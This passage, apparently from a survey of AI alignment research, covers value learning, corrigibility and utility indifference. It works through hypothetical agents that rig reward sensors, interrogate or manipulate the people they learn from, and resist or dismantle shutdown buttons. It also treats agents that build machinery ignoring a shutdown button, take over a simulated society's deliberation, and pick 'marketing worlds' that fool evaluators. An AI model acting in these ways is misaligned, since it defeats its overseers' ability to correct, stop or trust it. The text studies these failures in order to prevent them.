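In their chess example, an agent can keep a game neutral, which is worth 0, or lose it. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as 1. Without the restriction, it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1. In a lost position, only the second function could have produced that reward, so the agent becomes certain of that function and scores the loss as 1. The restriction forbids this, because B assigns a probability of 1 to that reward, while C assigns it only 1/3. If the agent loses without touching the sensor, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it keeps the game neutral.

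Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with five possible conditions of the outside world and four of the sensor, which could be accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the agent subject to their restriction could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The designer still has to make B and C agree when the sensor is honest. In their simulation, Everitt and Hutter took two states where they knew the sensor was honest and solved for the probabilities, across ten candidate utility functions, that would match the predicted rewards. They leave open what to do if no probabilities fit. Their proof covers only one action followed by one reward.

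Everitt and Hutter explain why giving the agent a formula that leaves out the reward from the start would fail over several steps. If C(u) never changed, the agent would never learn. If the designer updated C(u) after each reward, the agent would have a reason to avoid learning, so that its future selves would keep pursuing its present mix of goals.

### Free information and free reflection

Direct learning turns a question about values into a question about facts, so Good's theorem on free information applies to it. The proof is short. Let e be a possible result of looking, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a given that result. Then

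max_a Σ_e P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ_e P(e) × max_a EU(a | e).

The left side is the value of acting now, when the agent must choose a single action to cover every possible result. The right side is the value of looking first, when the agent can pick the best action for each result. It could still pick the same action every time, so looking can't lower its expected utility.

Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good had forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it observes, which is a strong assumption if a respondent's answer is unclear. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given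 the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. So the guarantee may not hold for a value learner that can't put an exact probability on each possible goal.

The theorem's other condition is that looking must not change the facts at stake. A direct learner meets it as long as asking doesn't alter θ or anything else that matters to the person. The child who knows that the parents disagree doesn't meet it, because the choice of whom to ask determines which career counts as success.

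London and Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for reflection on values, which differs mainly in what the agent divides up. Good's agent distinguishes states of the world and chooses an action for each, while theirs splits one of its actions into more specific versions and chooses the best. If the versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and the agent would otherwise have carried out the first with probability p, it gains at least max(u₁, u₂) − [p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂]. This amount is positive unless the two versions are equally good. London and Mohseni assume that exact ties have probability zero, so they can show that reflection has positive expected value, while Good's theorem shows only that the expected value of free information can't be negative.

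They also consider an agent that loses something each time it reflects. Suppose it expects to gain 3 from its first round of reflection, 1 from the second and 0.2 from the third, and loses 0.5 in each round. It should reflect twice and then act, for a net gain of 3.

The two results also differ when other people respond to what an agent does. Free information can then hurt the agent, because an opponent may act differently against a better-informed player. London and Mohseni argue that reflection can still help. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that, in a class of two-player games where one side's gain is initially the other's loss, both players' expected payoffs rise in the best equilibrium after one of them reflects. This shows that better outcomes become available,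 but not that the players will reach them. They also acknowledge that in some games, such as chess and poker, one player's gain remains the other's loss however much the players reflect.

### What the designer has to know in advance

A direct learner needs a **likelihood**, a rule for how probable each answer is given what the person wants and what the agent has done. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from data within the model, because it never observes the person's true goal. Suppose Ruth tells her robot a hundred times not to mop. She may dislike mopping and answer honestly, or she may like mopping and always say the opposite of what she means. Both explanations predict the same hundred answers, so the robot can choose between them only by using assumptions its designer supplied.

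Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people act roughly rationally. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If telling the robot to mop is worth 2 to Ruth and telling it to sweep is worth 0, she says "mop" with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. As Everitt and colleagues note, this assumption doesn't describe answers the agent has tampered with, which need not be rational. The meaning of an action can also depend on what the person thinks the robot will infer from it, as in the paperclip example, so a robot that uses a likelihood based on people acting alone will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

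The terms in the learning rule are also hard to define. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the agent learns by asking a parent, the designer has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply to the world. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they also assume that there is a definite goal to find. Whether people have settled values before anyone asks is a separate question.

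### Asking too forcefully

Even with a perfect likelihood, a direct learner still has an incentive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to get it. Suppose Ruth's robot thinks two goals are equally likely, and scores 10 for pursuing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. A polite question gets a correct answer 80% of the time, which gives an expected score of 8. Questioning her for an hour gets a correct answer 99% of the time, which gives an expected score of 9.9. The robot will question her for an hour unless it expects this to harm her by more than 1.9 points.

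The robot is trying to achieve what Ruth wants, so her dislike of being interrogated can count as a reason not to do it. But the robot has to know about that dislike, and give it enough weight, before it starts. Making the learning process uninfluenceable doesn't help, because the robot is only trying to learn the answer sooner or more accurately, not to change it.

### Corrections while the agent is running

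The last major difficulty is that people may want to change the learning process itself. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Ruth can replace the robot's learning rule halfway through, the robot's eventual goal depends on what she does, and the robot can influence her. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance.

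A direct learner treats a correction as one more piece of evidence. It can plan for corrections without resisting them, but it ignores any that it judges uninformative. This is useful if the correction is a mistake. But if the designer specified a likelihood under which shouting is just noise, the robot will ignore Ruth when she shouts at it to stop.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while the agent is running. Everitt and colleagues propose combining direct learning with planning that ignores future changes to the learning process. The agent would learn as usual but have no reason to stop people from replacing its learning method. If that method caused trouble, they could replace it with one that always returns the goal the agent has at that moment, and then correct the goal by hand. But like other agents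 that ignore changes to themselves, this agent would have no incentive to keep such corrections possible.

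## Counterfactual questions and compensating payments

A direct learner works only if its designer has correctly specified in advance how people's answers relate to what they want. Counterfactual questions and compensating payments instead start from whatever learning process the designer already has, even a riggable one, and remove the agent's incentive to manipulate it.

### Three instructions about an envelope

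Armstrong and colleagues introduce the first method with three instructions that people might give a new agent. The first is to maximise the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was there, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. The second is to maximise whatever will be in the envelope in an hour's time, which makes the process highly riggable because the agent can write the message itself. The third is to maximise what would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there, so this process is also uninfluenceable.

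The same idea works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π and defines the probability of each utility function u in each environment μ as

P(u | μ, η_π) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(u | h, ρ).

The first factor is the chance that the default policy would have led to history h in that environment. The second is the weight the original process would have given u after that history. Neither factor involves the agent's actual behaviour, so the goal depends only on the environment.

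Suppose the child who adopts whichever career a parent names has a default policy of asking the mother. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", banking is now the correct goal even if the child asks the father. His answer matters only as evidence about what she would have said.

### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. Some money directly north of the start is worth 10 if the goal is banking, and a stethoscope directly south is worth 1 if the goal is medicine. The agent loses 0.1 per move under either goal. It adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it gives each goal a weight of one half.

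They trained a standard agent, which used this rule directly, and a counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to walk east to the mother. Both used Q-learning over 36 states, one for each combination of the 12 squares and three possible beliefs (banking, medicine or undecided). An episode lasted at most ten steps, the exploration rate was 0.1, and they repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the value of the learned policies, taking the mother's answer as the correct goal.

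| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
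| They agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because banking becomes fully correct only once it has heard her answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four moves. In the second row, which is Cake or Death again, the standard agent avoids both parents, which lets it count the money at half its value, for a total of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing and the agent has lost 0.1.

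In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. This does no harm when the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, so its overall average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother.

The size of this last gap depends on the experimenters' choice to count the mother's answer as correct because the default policy visits her. If that policy had visited the father instead, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 in the third row too. The experiment shows that the construction stops the agent from asking needless questions and from avoiding questions, but it can't show that the mother was the right person to ask.

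### What the default policy has to do

The formula makes learning uninfluenceable under any default policy, including useless ones. A harmless default of standing still and asking nobody would give each career a weight of one half in every environment, so the agent would always head for the money. A default of threatening the mother would define the correct goal as whatever she would say under threat.

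However, the default can be a bad way to behave. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who arrive are adults, and two thirds look like the age group they belong to. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks the documents of 1% of the people it doesn't ask, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake found. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult is worth about 0.50 per person, but giving them to everyone is worth 0.99, so the robot gives them to everyone.

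To prevent this, the designer can make the score for a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. Only the customer's age determines that, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Following this default policy would be worth −1 per person, but the robot only has to work out what would have happened under it.

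Everitt and colleagues note that methods like this one, which define the goal by a hidden fact the agent cannot influence, are harder to specify and need more computation than methods that use the agent's current reward function.

More seriously, the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose Ruth's robot pursues whatever goal she would have stated if it had stayed switched off, and she would have said "mop". After the robot has mopped for a week, she sees the floorboards warping and tells it to stop. If the robot had stayed off, she would never have seen the damage, so her order doesn't change what she would have said, and the robot keeps mopping. A default policy of mopping for a week and then asking her would have taken her complaint into account, but the designer would have had to foresee the need for that policy.

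Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use if people want actual control over the agent. Their alternative, the causal counterfactual, ties the goal to chance events that the agent can't affect. In the concert example, a drink now counts only if the human happened to check that customer's identification. Serving a checked adult is worth 1 and serving a checked minor −1. The human corrects the wristband of everyone they check, so the robot still gains nothing by handing out extra ones. But a checked customer wearing a wristband at the bar must be an adult, and one without a wristband must be a minor. The robot therefore serves people with wristbands and no one else, so whoever controls the actual wristbands controls whom it serves.

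This works only while the robot thinks a check might have taken place. If it learned that nobody had checked a customer, serving that customer would be worth 0 either way, and the wristband would no longer affect its decision.

### Paying for a change of values

The second method, indifference, grew out of the problem of switching an AI off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives people don't fully understand, and a guard with a finger on a detonator in case the AI turns on them. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. It would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

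In his 2015 paper, Armstrong describes how to arrange this. The shutdown signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designer then changes the utility function so that each world in which the signal gets through scores the same as the otherwise identical world in which the device blocks it. The designer doesn't need to understand the rest of the utility function to do this.

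Armstrong later realised that a similar adjustment could make an agent indifferent to having its values changed. *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the foundation, the donor can switch to Oxfam and lose nothing, since 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. A designer can instead compensate an agent by adding directly to its utility.

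Suppose the agent now maximises u, and a signal may tell it to maximise v. Let u→v be the event that the signal gets through, and u→u the very unlikely event that the device blocks it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's overall utility U changes from u to

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u).

The first expected value is what the agent expects to achieve under v after the change. The second is what it would have expected to achieve under u without the change. The agent calculates both at the moment of the change, and they stay constant afterward.

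Suppose the agent expects 10 under u and 4 under v. Its new utility is v − 4 + 10 = v + 6, and since it expects v to be 4, it expects a total of 10, so it has no reason to resist the signal. It also has no reason to steer towards an easier goal. If the signal instead switched it to a function w under which it expected 50, the correction would be −50 + 10, and the total would again be 10. If it made v easier in advance, so that it expected 9 instead of 4, the correction would be −9 + 10, and the total would still be 10. But if it gave up 1 unit of u to influence the signal, it would expect a total of 9 whichever function it ended up with.

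After the change, the agent has an incentive to pursue its new goal, because the 6 is fixed and only v can still vary. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts only to maximise u before the change and only to maximise v afterwards, provided the utility it can achieve is bounded.

An earlier version of the correction formula subtracted the value of the changed future according to the old function, as in the charity example. Suppose v is u − 10, which ranks every outcome the same way as u. The agent would behave identically under either function, so the two expected values in the correction would cancel, leaving the agent 10 worse off after the change. It would therefore resist the change. If v were u + 10, it would give up as much as 10 to bring the change about. Subtracting the new function's expected value instead removes both incentives.

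### Which changes count

Several commenters on the post thought that such an agent would be too compliant. One argued that it wouldn't resist a saboteur who changed its values, and might even overwrite them itself to free memory. Armstrong replied that the payment applies only to changes the designer has specified, such as those that follow certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent will resist any others. The designer therefore has to describe the permitted changes correctly. According to the post, the formula doesn't specify when or how values should change, so an agent with a stupid rule for changing its values will change them in a stupid way.

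Another commenter found indifference attractive because it leaves the designer little else to define. A young AI might take its values from an input field that its programmers control. It is easier to describe that field than to safely define the true goal behind it. Indifference would give this AI some of the good behaviour of an AI that had a safe definition of the goal.

A third commenter asked why anyone needed the payments, since designers could instead make the agent almost certain that its values would never change. Armstrong answered that an indifferent agent has no false beliefs. It knows the change is coming but can't gain anything by using that knowledge.

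This difference in belief has little effect on how the agent plans. Suppose it can add 3 to u now or 5 later, when it will be maximising v. It waits for the 5, but by then it no longer cares about u, so it gets neither. It would also accept a bet that adds 1 to u if the device blocks the signal and subtracts 100 from v if it doesn't, because the correction cancels the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related equivalence for events the agent can't influence. An agent whose score is a fixed constant whenever the event happens behaves exactly like one that thinks the event is impossible.

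### Machinery that won't stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine what such an agent neglects. They study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. They want the agent to pursue its normal goal unless someone presses the button, to shut down if someone does, and to do nothing to cause or prevent a press. Any successors or subsystems it builds should also obey the button.

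A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. If the reward is too small, the agent may stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent may do something harmful to frighten them into pressing it. A reward that starts out exactly right will be wrong after the agent wins the lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore use a variant of Armstrong's correction. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus

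E(normal score | no press) − E(shutdown score | press),

where both expected values depend on the agent's first action.

The agent then shuts down when told to, but beforehand it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button would take extra time and lower its normal score by 0.01. Letting them ignore the button would lower its shutdown score by 1,000. The correction then rises by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent counts only the 0.01 and writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would make this choice however small the gain and however large the loss.

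Indifference doesn't protect the button itself either. Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI may dismantle its shutdown equipment if it needs the raw materials, and says designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

He also accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny amount of extra value now. He calls this a feature of the set-up, because indifference requires it, but says it may still be undesirable. An agent that considered what it would want after the change would have a reason to influence the change.

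Soares and colleagues, who include Armstrong, write that Armstrong's version of the correction avoids the failure with successors but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs. In his own paper, Armstrong is less confident. He lists successors that lack the updating component among the problems Soares and colleagues raised, and says that "a small tweak" may resolve these problems. His theorem also suggests that the failure could occur, since an agent that acts purely to maximise u would choose the quicker software.

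### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found a second flaw. Suppose the agent's normal score will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal score given no press is 10, and the correction raises the total for tails to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

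If the agent can't reach the button, it may commit to doing damage after any disappointing result so that people will press the button. It may also try to change its programmers if it expects them to shut it down after something it regards as good news.

This flaw looks easier to repair. The correction depends only on the agent's first action, so it is the same however the coin lands. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help, and Armstrong's random device appears to provide it in this example. If the coin lands tails and the arm sends the signal, the agent receives what it would have got if the device had blocked that signal, which is 0. The arm is then worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, no more than watching.

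### Giving the agent a small stake in its next goal

The failure with successors is harder to fix because it comes from the same cancellation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out the related weakness that an agent could delete the correction without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the new goal's full expected value, by multiplying that value by 1 − ε for some small ε. They think this would make the correction more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour otherwise unchanged.

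With ε = 0.01 and the earlier numbers, the agent's utility after the change is v − 0.99 × 4 + 10, which it expects to total 10.04. This gives it a stake of 0.04 in being able to pursue v. If a shortcut would add 0.01 to u but make v unachievable, the agent would refuse it, whereas a fully indifferent agent would accept. But the agent also has a small reason to influence which goal it gets. A switch to w, worth 50, would bring the total to 10.5, so the agent would give up to 0.46 to get w instead of v. The adjustment therefore gives the new goal some protection but brings back a little of the incentive to manipulate.

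*Learning values versus indifference* describes the same trade-off for learning in general. An ordinary value learner has a reason to preserve its learning process and a reason to push for the easier goal, while an indifferent agent has neither. The author tried to keep the reason to preserve learning and remove the reason to push for the easier goal. He added a constant to the harder goal, so that both are worth the same when the agent knows which to pursue. If the goals are worth 10 and 4, the constant is 6. The agent would then expect 10 whichever answer it got, and usually less if it acted without knowing. He couldn't get this to work. One difficulty, described by a commenter who had discussed it with him, is that the expected values depend on what has happened so far, so a constant that balances the goals today may not balance them after the agent's next action.

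Other agents make indifference harder to maintain. Armstrong's *indifference multiple changes multiple agents* extends the method to several changes of values and several agents. A commenter objected that agents who join later could break the indifference, and that computing the corrections requires counterfactuals about how the other agents reason.

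## Asking simulated or idealised people

Unlike a real person, someone who exists only in a calculation can't be physically bribed, threatened or operated on by an agent, so several researchers define utility as the verdict of a modelled or idealised respondent. Their definitions resemble the counterfactual goals already described, but the designer specifies who answers and under what conditions, rather than specifying a default policy for the agent.

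### Hibbard's model humans

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) doubts that people can write down their values as rules. He compares the task to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules. He therefore wants an agent to learn a statistical model of people and direct its questions to that model.

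Learning such a model takes a powerful system, but a powerful system is dangerous until it knows what people value. Hibbard proposes solving this with two agents, a modelling agent and an acting agent. The modelling agent only observes, while many assistants each talk to one person. The assistants don't communicate with one another, so none of them builds a picture of society as a whole. After a period the designers choose, the modelling agent reports its model, and the acting agent uses it to plan.

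To score a possible future, the acting agent asks each model person for a number between 0 and 1. The model is partly random, so the agent averages over the ways the conversation could go:

Σ_z P(z) × w(z) / Σ_z P(z).

Here z ranges over the conversations in which the model person answers within a time limit, and w(z) is the answer. Suppose the model of Ruth answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs out of time. Her score for that future is (0.54 + 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.8. For young children, the agent asks models of their parents or guardians. The designers don't need to understand how the model works, because the agent questions it in ordinary language.

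In the simplest version, the agent asks each simulated person about their own life at the end of the imagined future. Hibbard illustrates why this fails with the example of an agent that earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whether it helps or not. Simulating the man doesn't prevent this, because an accurate simulation includes the operation and predicts that he will be delighted afterwards.

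Hibbard's remedy is a utility function with three arguments, u(h_m, h_x, h′). The agent learns its model from the history h_m. The history h_x determines which moment's people do the judging, and h′ is the future they judge. The acting agent sets h_x equal to h_m, so people as they are now judge every future. For Ruth, the scores might be as follows.

| Future | Score from Ruth as she would be then | Score from Ruth as she is now |
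|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans her floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The robot operates on her brain | 1 | 0.05 |

Since present-day Ruth has not lived through these futures, the agent has to show them to her. It runs the model at two points in time and connects the two runs through an interactive display. The model of present-day Ruth sees and hears a short period at the end of the imagined future, choosing where to look, until she gives a number.

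This answers the brain-surgery case, because nothing the agent does later can change the people it modelled at h_m. It works much like judging the future with the present utility function, except that a modelled population replaces the function. Hibbard also fixes the list of people, so the agent gains nothing by creating new ones who are easy to please. He keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0. If three people give scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. Killing the third person would raise the average to 0.9 if the dead were dropped from it, but lower it to 0.6 if they counted as 0.

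He prefers to apply a function f to each score rather than use a plain average. The function rises more slowly at higher scores, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. With f(x) = (3x − x²) / 2, for example, raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

Keeping the same judges forever would also be a mistake. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he has the agent relearn people's values periodically. An agent that judges by its present values may resist these updates, so he makes them part of its definition instead of letting the agent decide whether they are worthwhile. To keep the updates stable, he proposes a further design in which the agent models itself.

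### Respondents who have thought for longer

The simulated people in Hibbard's proposal judge with their present knowledge, including their mistakes. Other proposals ask what people would want if their judgement were better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which improves a person's judgement through more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and better self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on a family might drop the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change their mind after seeing how much bitterness lay behind the wish. **Coherent extrapolated volition** applies this to all of humanity, and the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

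That describes a standard but gives an AI nothing to calculate. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to supply a precise definition. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano didn't think his definition solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

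The definition's two main ingredients are H, a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, and T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power. *What is paul-boxing?* explains that the original method for obtaining H was to record what a person in a box perceived and did, then take the simplest model that fitted the record. The definition puts the modelled person in an environment with T and lets them think for as long as necessary. Christiano, who presented the idea for discussion in *formalizing value extrapolation*, adds that the person would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. At the end, the process outputs a single number, which the real AI tries to make as high as possible.

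No real computer could run this process, but Christiano argues that the AI only has to reason about it, just as we can be fairly confident without running it that it would give torture a low score. One commenter doubted that an AI could always do the same. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that nobody can practically reverse, and an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. People who knew where the code came from could still say that torture would score badly, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition. Christiano answered that the AI can use people's understanding of one another, for instance by asking them. The commenter replied that it isn't clear what the AI would ask, since nobody can formally define "torture". The objection is strongest against an AI that knows little beyond its own definition, because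 one that already understands people well mainly has to recognise whom the definition describes.

Other commenters worried that the person inside the simulation, given unlimited computing power, could put off the work indefinitely or get lost in simulated company, and that their values might drift before they had built a community able to prevent it. The simulated people might also be selfish and direct the AI to benefit them instead of the people outside. Christiano acknowledged that values could change in other ways. For example, a person who found an infinitely powerful computer would realise that their situation was hypothetical, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

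Christiano later said that newer ideas had mostly superseded the box, and that the more important part was seeing what a person would actually do in a favourable environment. His *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as the judgement one would reach about it after idealised reflection.

Tamsin Leake's **question-answer counterfactual intervals** (QACI) start from a real event instead of an imaginary environment. A person receives a file containing a question and, after some interval, produces a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. If the interval is already over, the AI can't influence the person while they answer. The person can also use their answer to start another interval with a new question, so a chain of short intervals can add up to a long deliberation.

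The AI has to find these files in a mathematical description of the universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The function must also let the AI put a different piece of data in the same place and extract the answer from the altered world the same way as from the original. Most ways of splitting a world will return garbage when the AI applies them to another world. The hope is that enough will work for the right answer to stand out from the noise. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson turn the scheme into a full mathematical definition, which they believe fills in most of the critical details.

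### An agent inside its own utility function

The agent can't physically reach any of these respondents, but it may still be able to influence their verdict. Demski's distinction between an easy and a hard problem, mentioned earlier, helps explain how. An observation-utility agent solves the easy problem by running its utility function on imagined futures. In the hard problem, the agent can't run the function. Even with a precise definition, such as "whatever this ideal society would decide", it has to reason about the result as it would about any other unknown fact. Its own decision may then be evidence about the result.

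Demski's example works as follows.

1. An AI's goal is to do what an ideal version of human society would decide is best. The AI can't simulate this society, so it estimates what the society would decide.
2. The people in the ideal society realise that they are part of a thought experiment and that their verdict will guide the real world. They simulate the real world to understand it better, and their simulation contains an exact copy of the AI.
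3. The copy runs the same program on the same information as the real AI, so whatever the real AI decides, the copy decides too.
4. Suppose the copy could break out of the simulation and control the society's deliberations. By deciding to do this, the AI makes it true that the ideal society endorses whatever goal is easiest to satisfy.

The society doesn't exist, and the AI has not tampered with anything in the real world. But the AI's calculation favours taking over the deliberation for the same reason that a reward learner's calculation favours reprogramming its reward box.

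Suppose the AI thinks the society, if left alone, would choose human flourishing with probability 0.95 and a desert full of marbles with probability 0.05. The AI can score 0.6 on flourishing or 1 on marbles, and working on either scores 0 on the other.

| Plan | Counting the plan's effect on the verdict | Ignoring that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the society alone and work on flourishing | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
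| Take over any such society and make marbles | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, as in the right-hand column. The society can then build as many copies of the AI as it likes. Demski prefers this to hoping that the society never builds one, because that would make the AI's good behaviour depend on what those people do.

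The fix is a form of indifference, and it also resembles causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Nothing the AI does in the real world can cause a hypothetical society to reach a different verdict. The rival evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence for, so it would favour the takeover.

Demski doubts that this solves the hard problem. In the easy problem, running the utility function directly removes the need for patches such as punishing the agent for tampering. Demski doesn't see an equally clean step for the hard problem, and the work on indifference shows how difficult it is to find one.

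Causal reasoning also has trouble with copies. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if two robots have the same program and experiences, whether one robot controls both robots' actions depends on where we draw the boundary around it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each of two identical agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed will betray it, and so will the twin. A designer might therefore want an AI to take account of its copies when it cooperates with them, but to ignore them when it estimates its own utility.

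An agent that is part of the world it reasons about may be unable to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about the results. If it searches for long enough, it proves that taking the $10 would give it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program never takes the $10, and in logic a false statement implies anything. To ignore its influence on the verdict, an agent needs a reliable way to imagine other actions while holding the verdict fixed, and Demski and Garrabrant count such reasoning among the open problems.

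A commenter had raised much the same danger against Christiano's proposal in 2012, and called it a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the AI can't control a process that takes no input from it, so the simulated people should refuse to run the AI. But Christiano wanted them to run it once they were capable enough. They could then watch it reason and set the number to encourage good behaviour, such as replacing itself with a better kind of agent.

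Demski's fix would break this arrangement. Christiano's process outputs a single number, and the real AI can affect that number only because the process may take account of what the AI does. If the AI ignores this influence, every action looks equally good to it. The fix works better if the society produces a rule for scoring worlds, because the AI can then hold the rule fixed and still prefer some worlds to others.

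The simulated people in Hibbard's proposal have only a limited time to look at a future and score it. This gives them little opportunity to build a copy of the agent, but also little time to notice that something is wrong with what they are seeing.

### What the respondent gets to see

A simulated respondent can still be misled. Hibbard's acting agent supplies the program that turns an imagined future into a display. If the agent could adjust this program, it could show every respondent a flattering picture. The designer could prevent that by fixing the program in advance, but the agent would still choose which futures to bring about, and would look for those that score highest.

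In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong uses the term "marketing world" for a world that scores highly because it is optimised to impress an inspector. Such a world may be terrible in every respect the inspector doesn't notice. A genuinely good world is unlikely to score as highly, because its inhabitants spend their time living well rather than displaying their happiness to a possible observer.

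Suppose Ruth gives 0.9 to a future in which her family is well. In another future, her family is miserable, but everyone has rehearsed a cheerful dinner for the short period she can inspect, and she gives it 0.97. The agent chooses the second future, without having altered Ruth or shown her an inaccurate picture. Hibbard acknowledges that looking at a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects people on the whole to give low scores to catastrophes they can see. That expectation is reasonable for futures picked at random, but much less reassuring for futures that an agent has selected from an enormous number because people score them highly.

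Longer inspections would expose some staged dinners, but people also care about things that no display can show directly. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer from their own models of the world and don't observe. Ruth wants her friends to be sincere, and she judges their sincerity from how they behave. If an agent shows her only their behaviour, she still has to infer whether they are sincere, and she could get it wrong. To report on their sincerity directly, the agent would have to know what in its own model corresponds to Ruth's idea of sincerity.

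The other proposals give the agent less control over the presentation. In QACI, the designers can write the question in advance and ask for a utility function, so the respondent never has to judge futures that the agent has selected. Christiano's person can start with no input from the AI and choose what to investigate. Both can still go wrong if the respondent encounters a persuasive but mistaken argument while deliberating, or builds an adviser that misleads them. If the respondent hands over a flawed scoring rule, the agent can search for worlds that score well because of the flaw after the respondent has stopped checking.

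## The case against searching for the plan an evaluator scores highest

A flawed evaluator does little harm until something searches for plans that it scores highly. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that this search is the basic mistake in many proposals for giving an AI good goals. The evaluator might be a formula, a learned model or an idealised society. An agent whose only aim is to find the plan it scores highest gains by finding the evaluator's mistakes.

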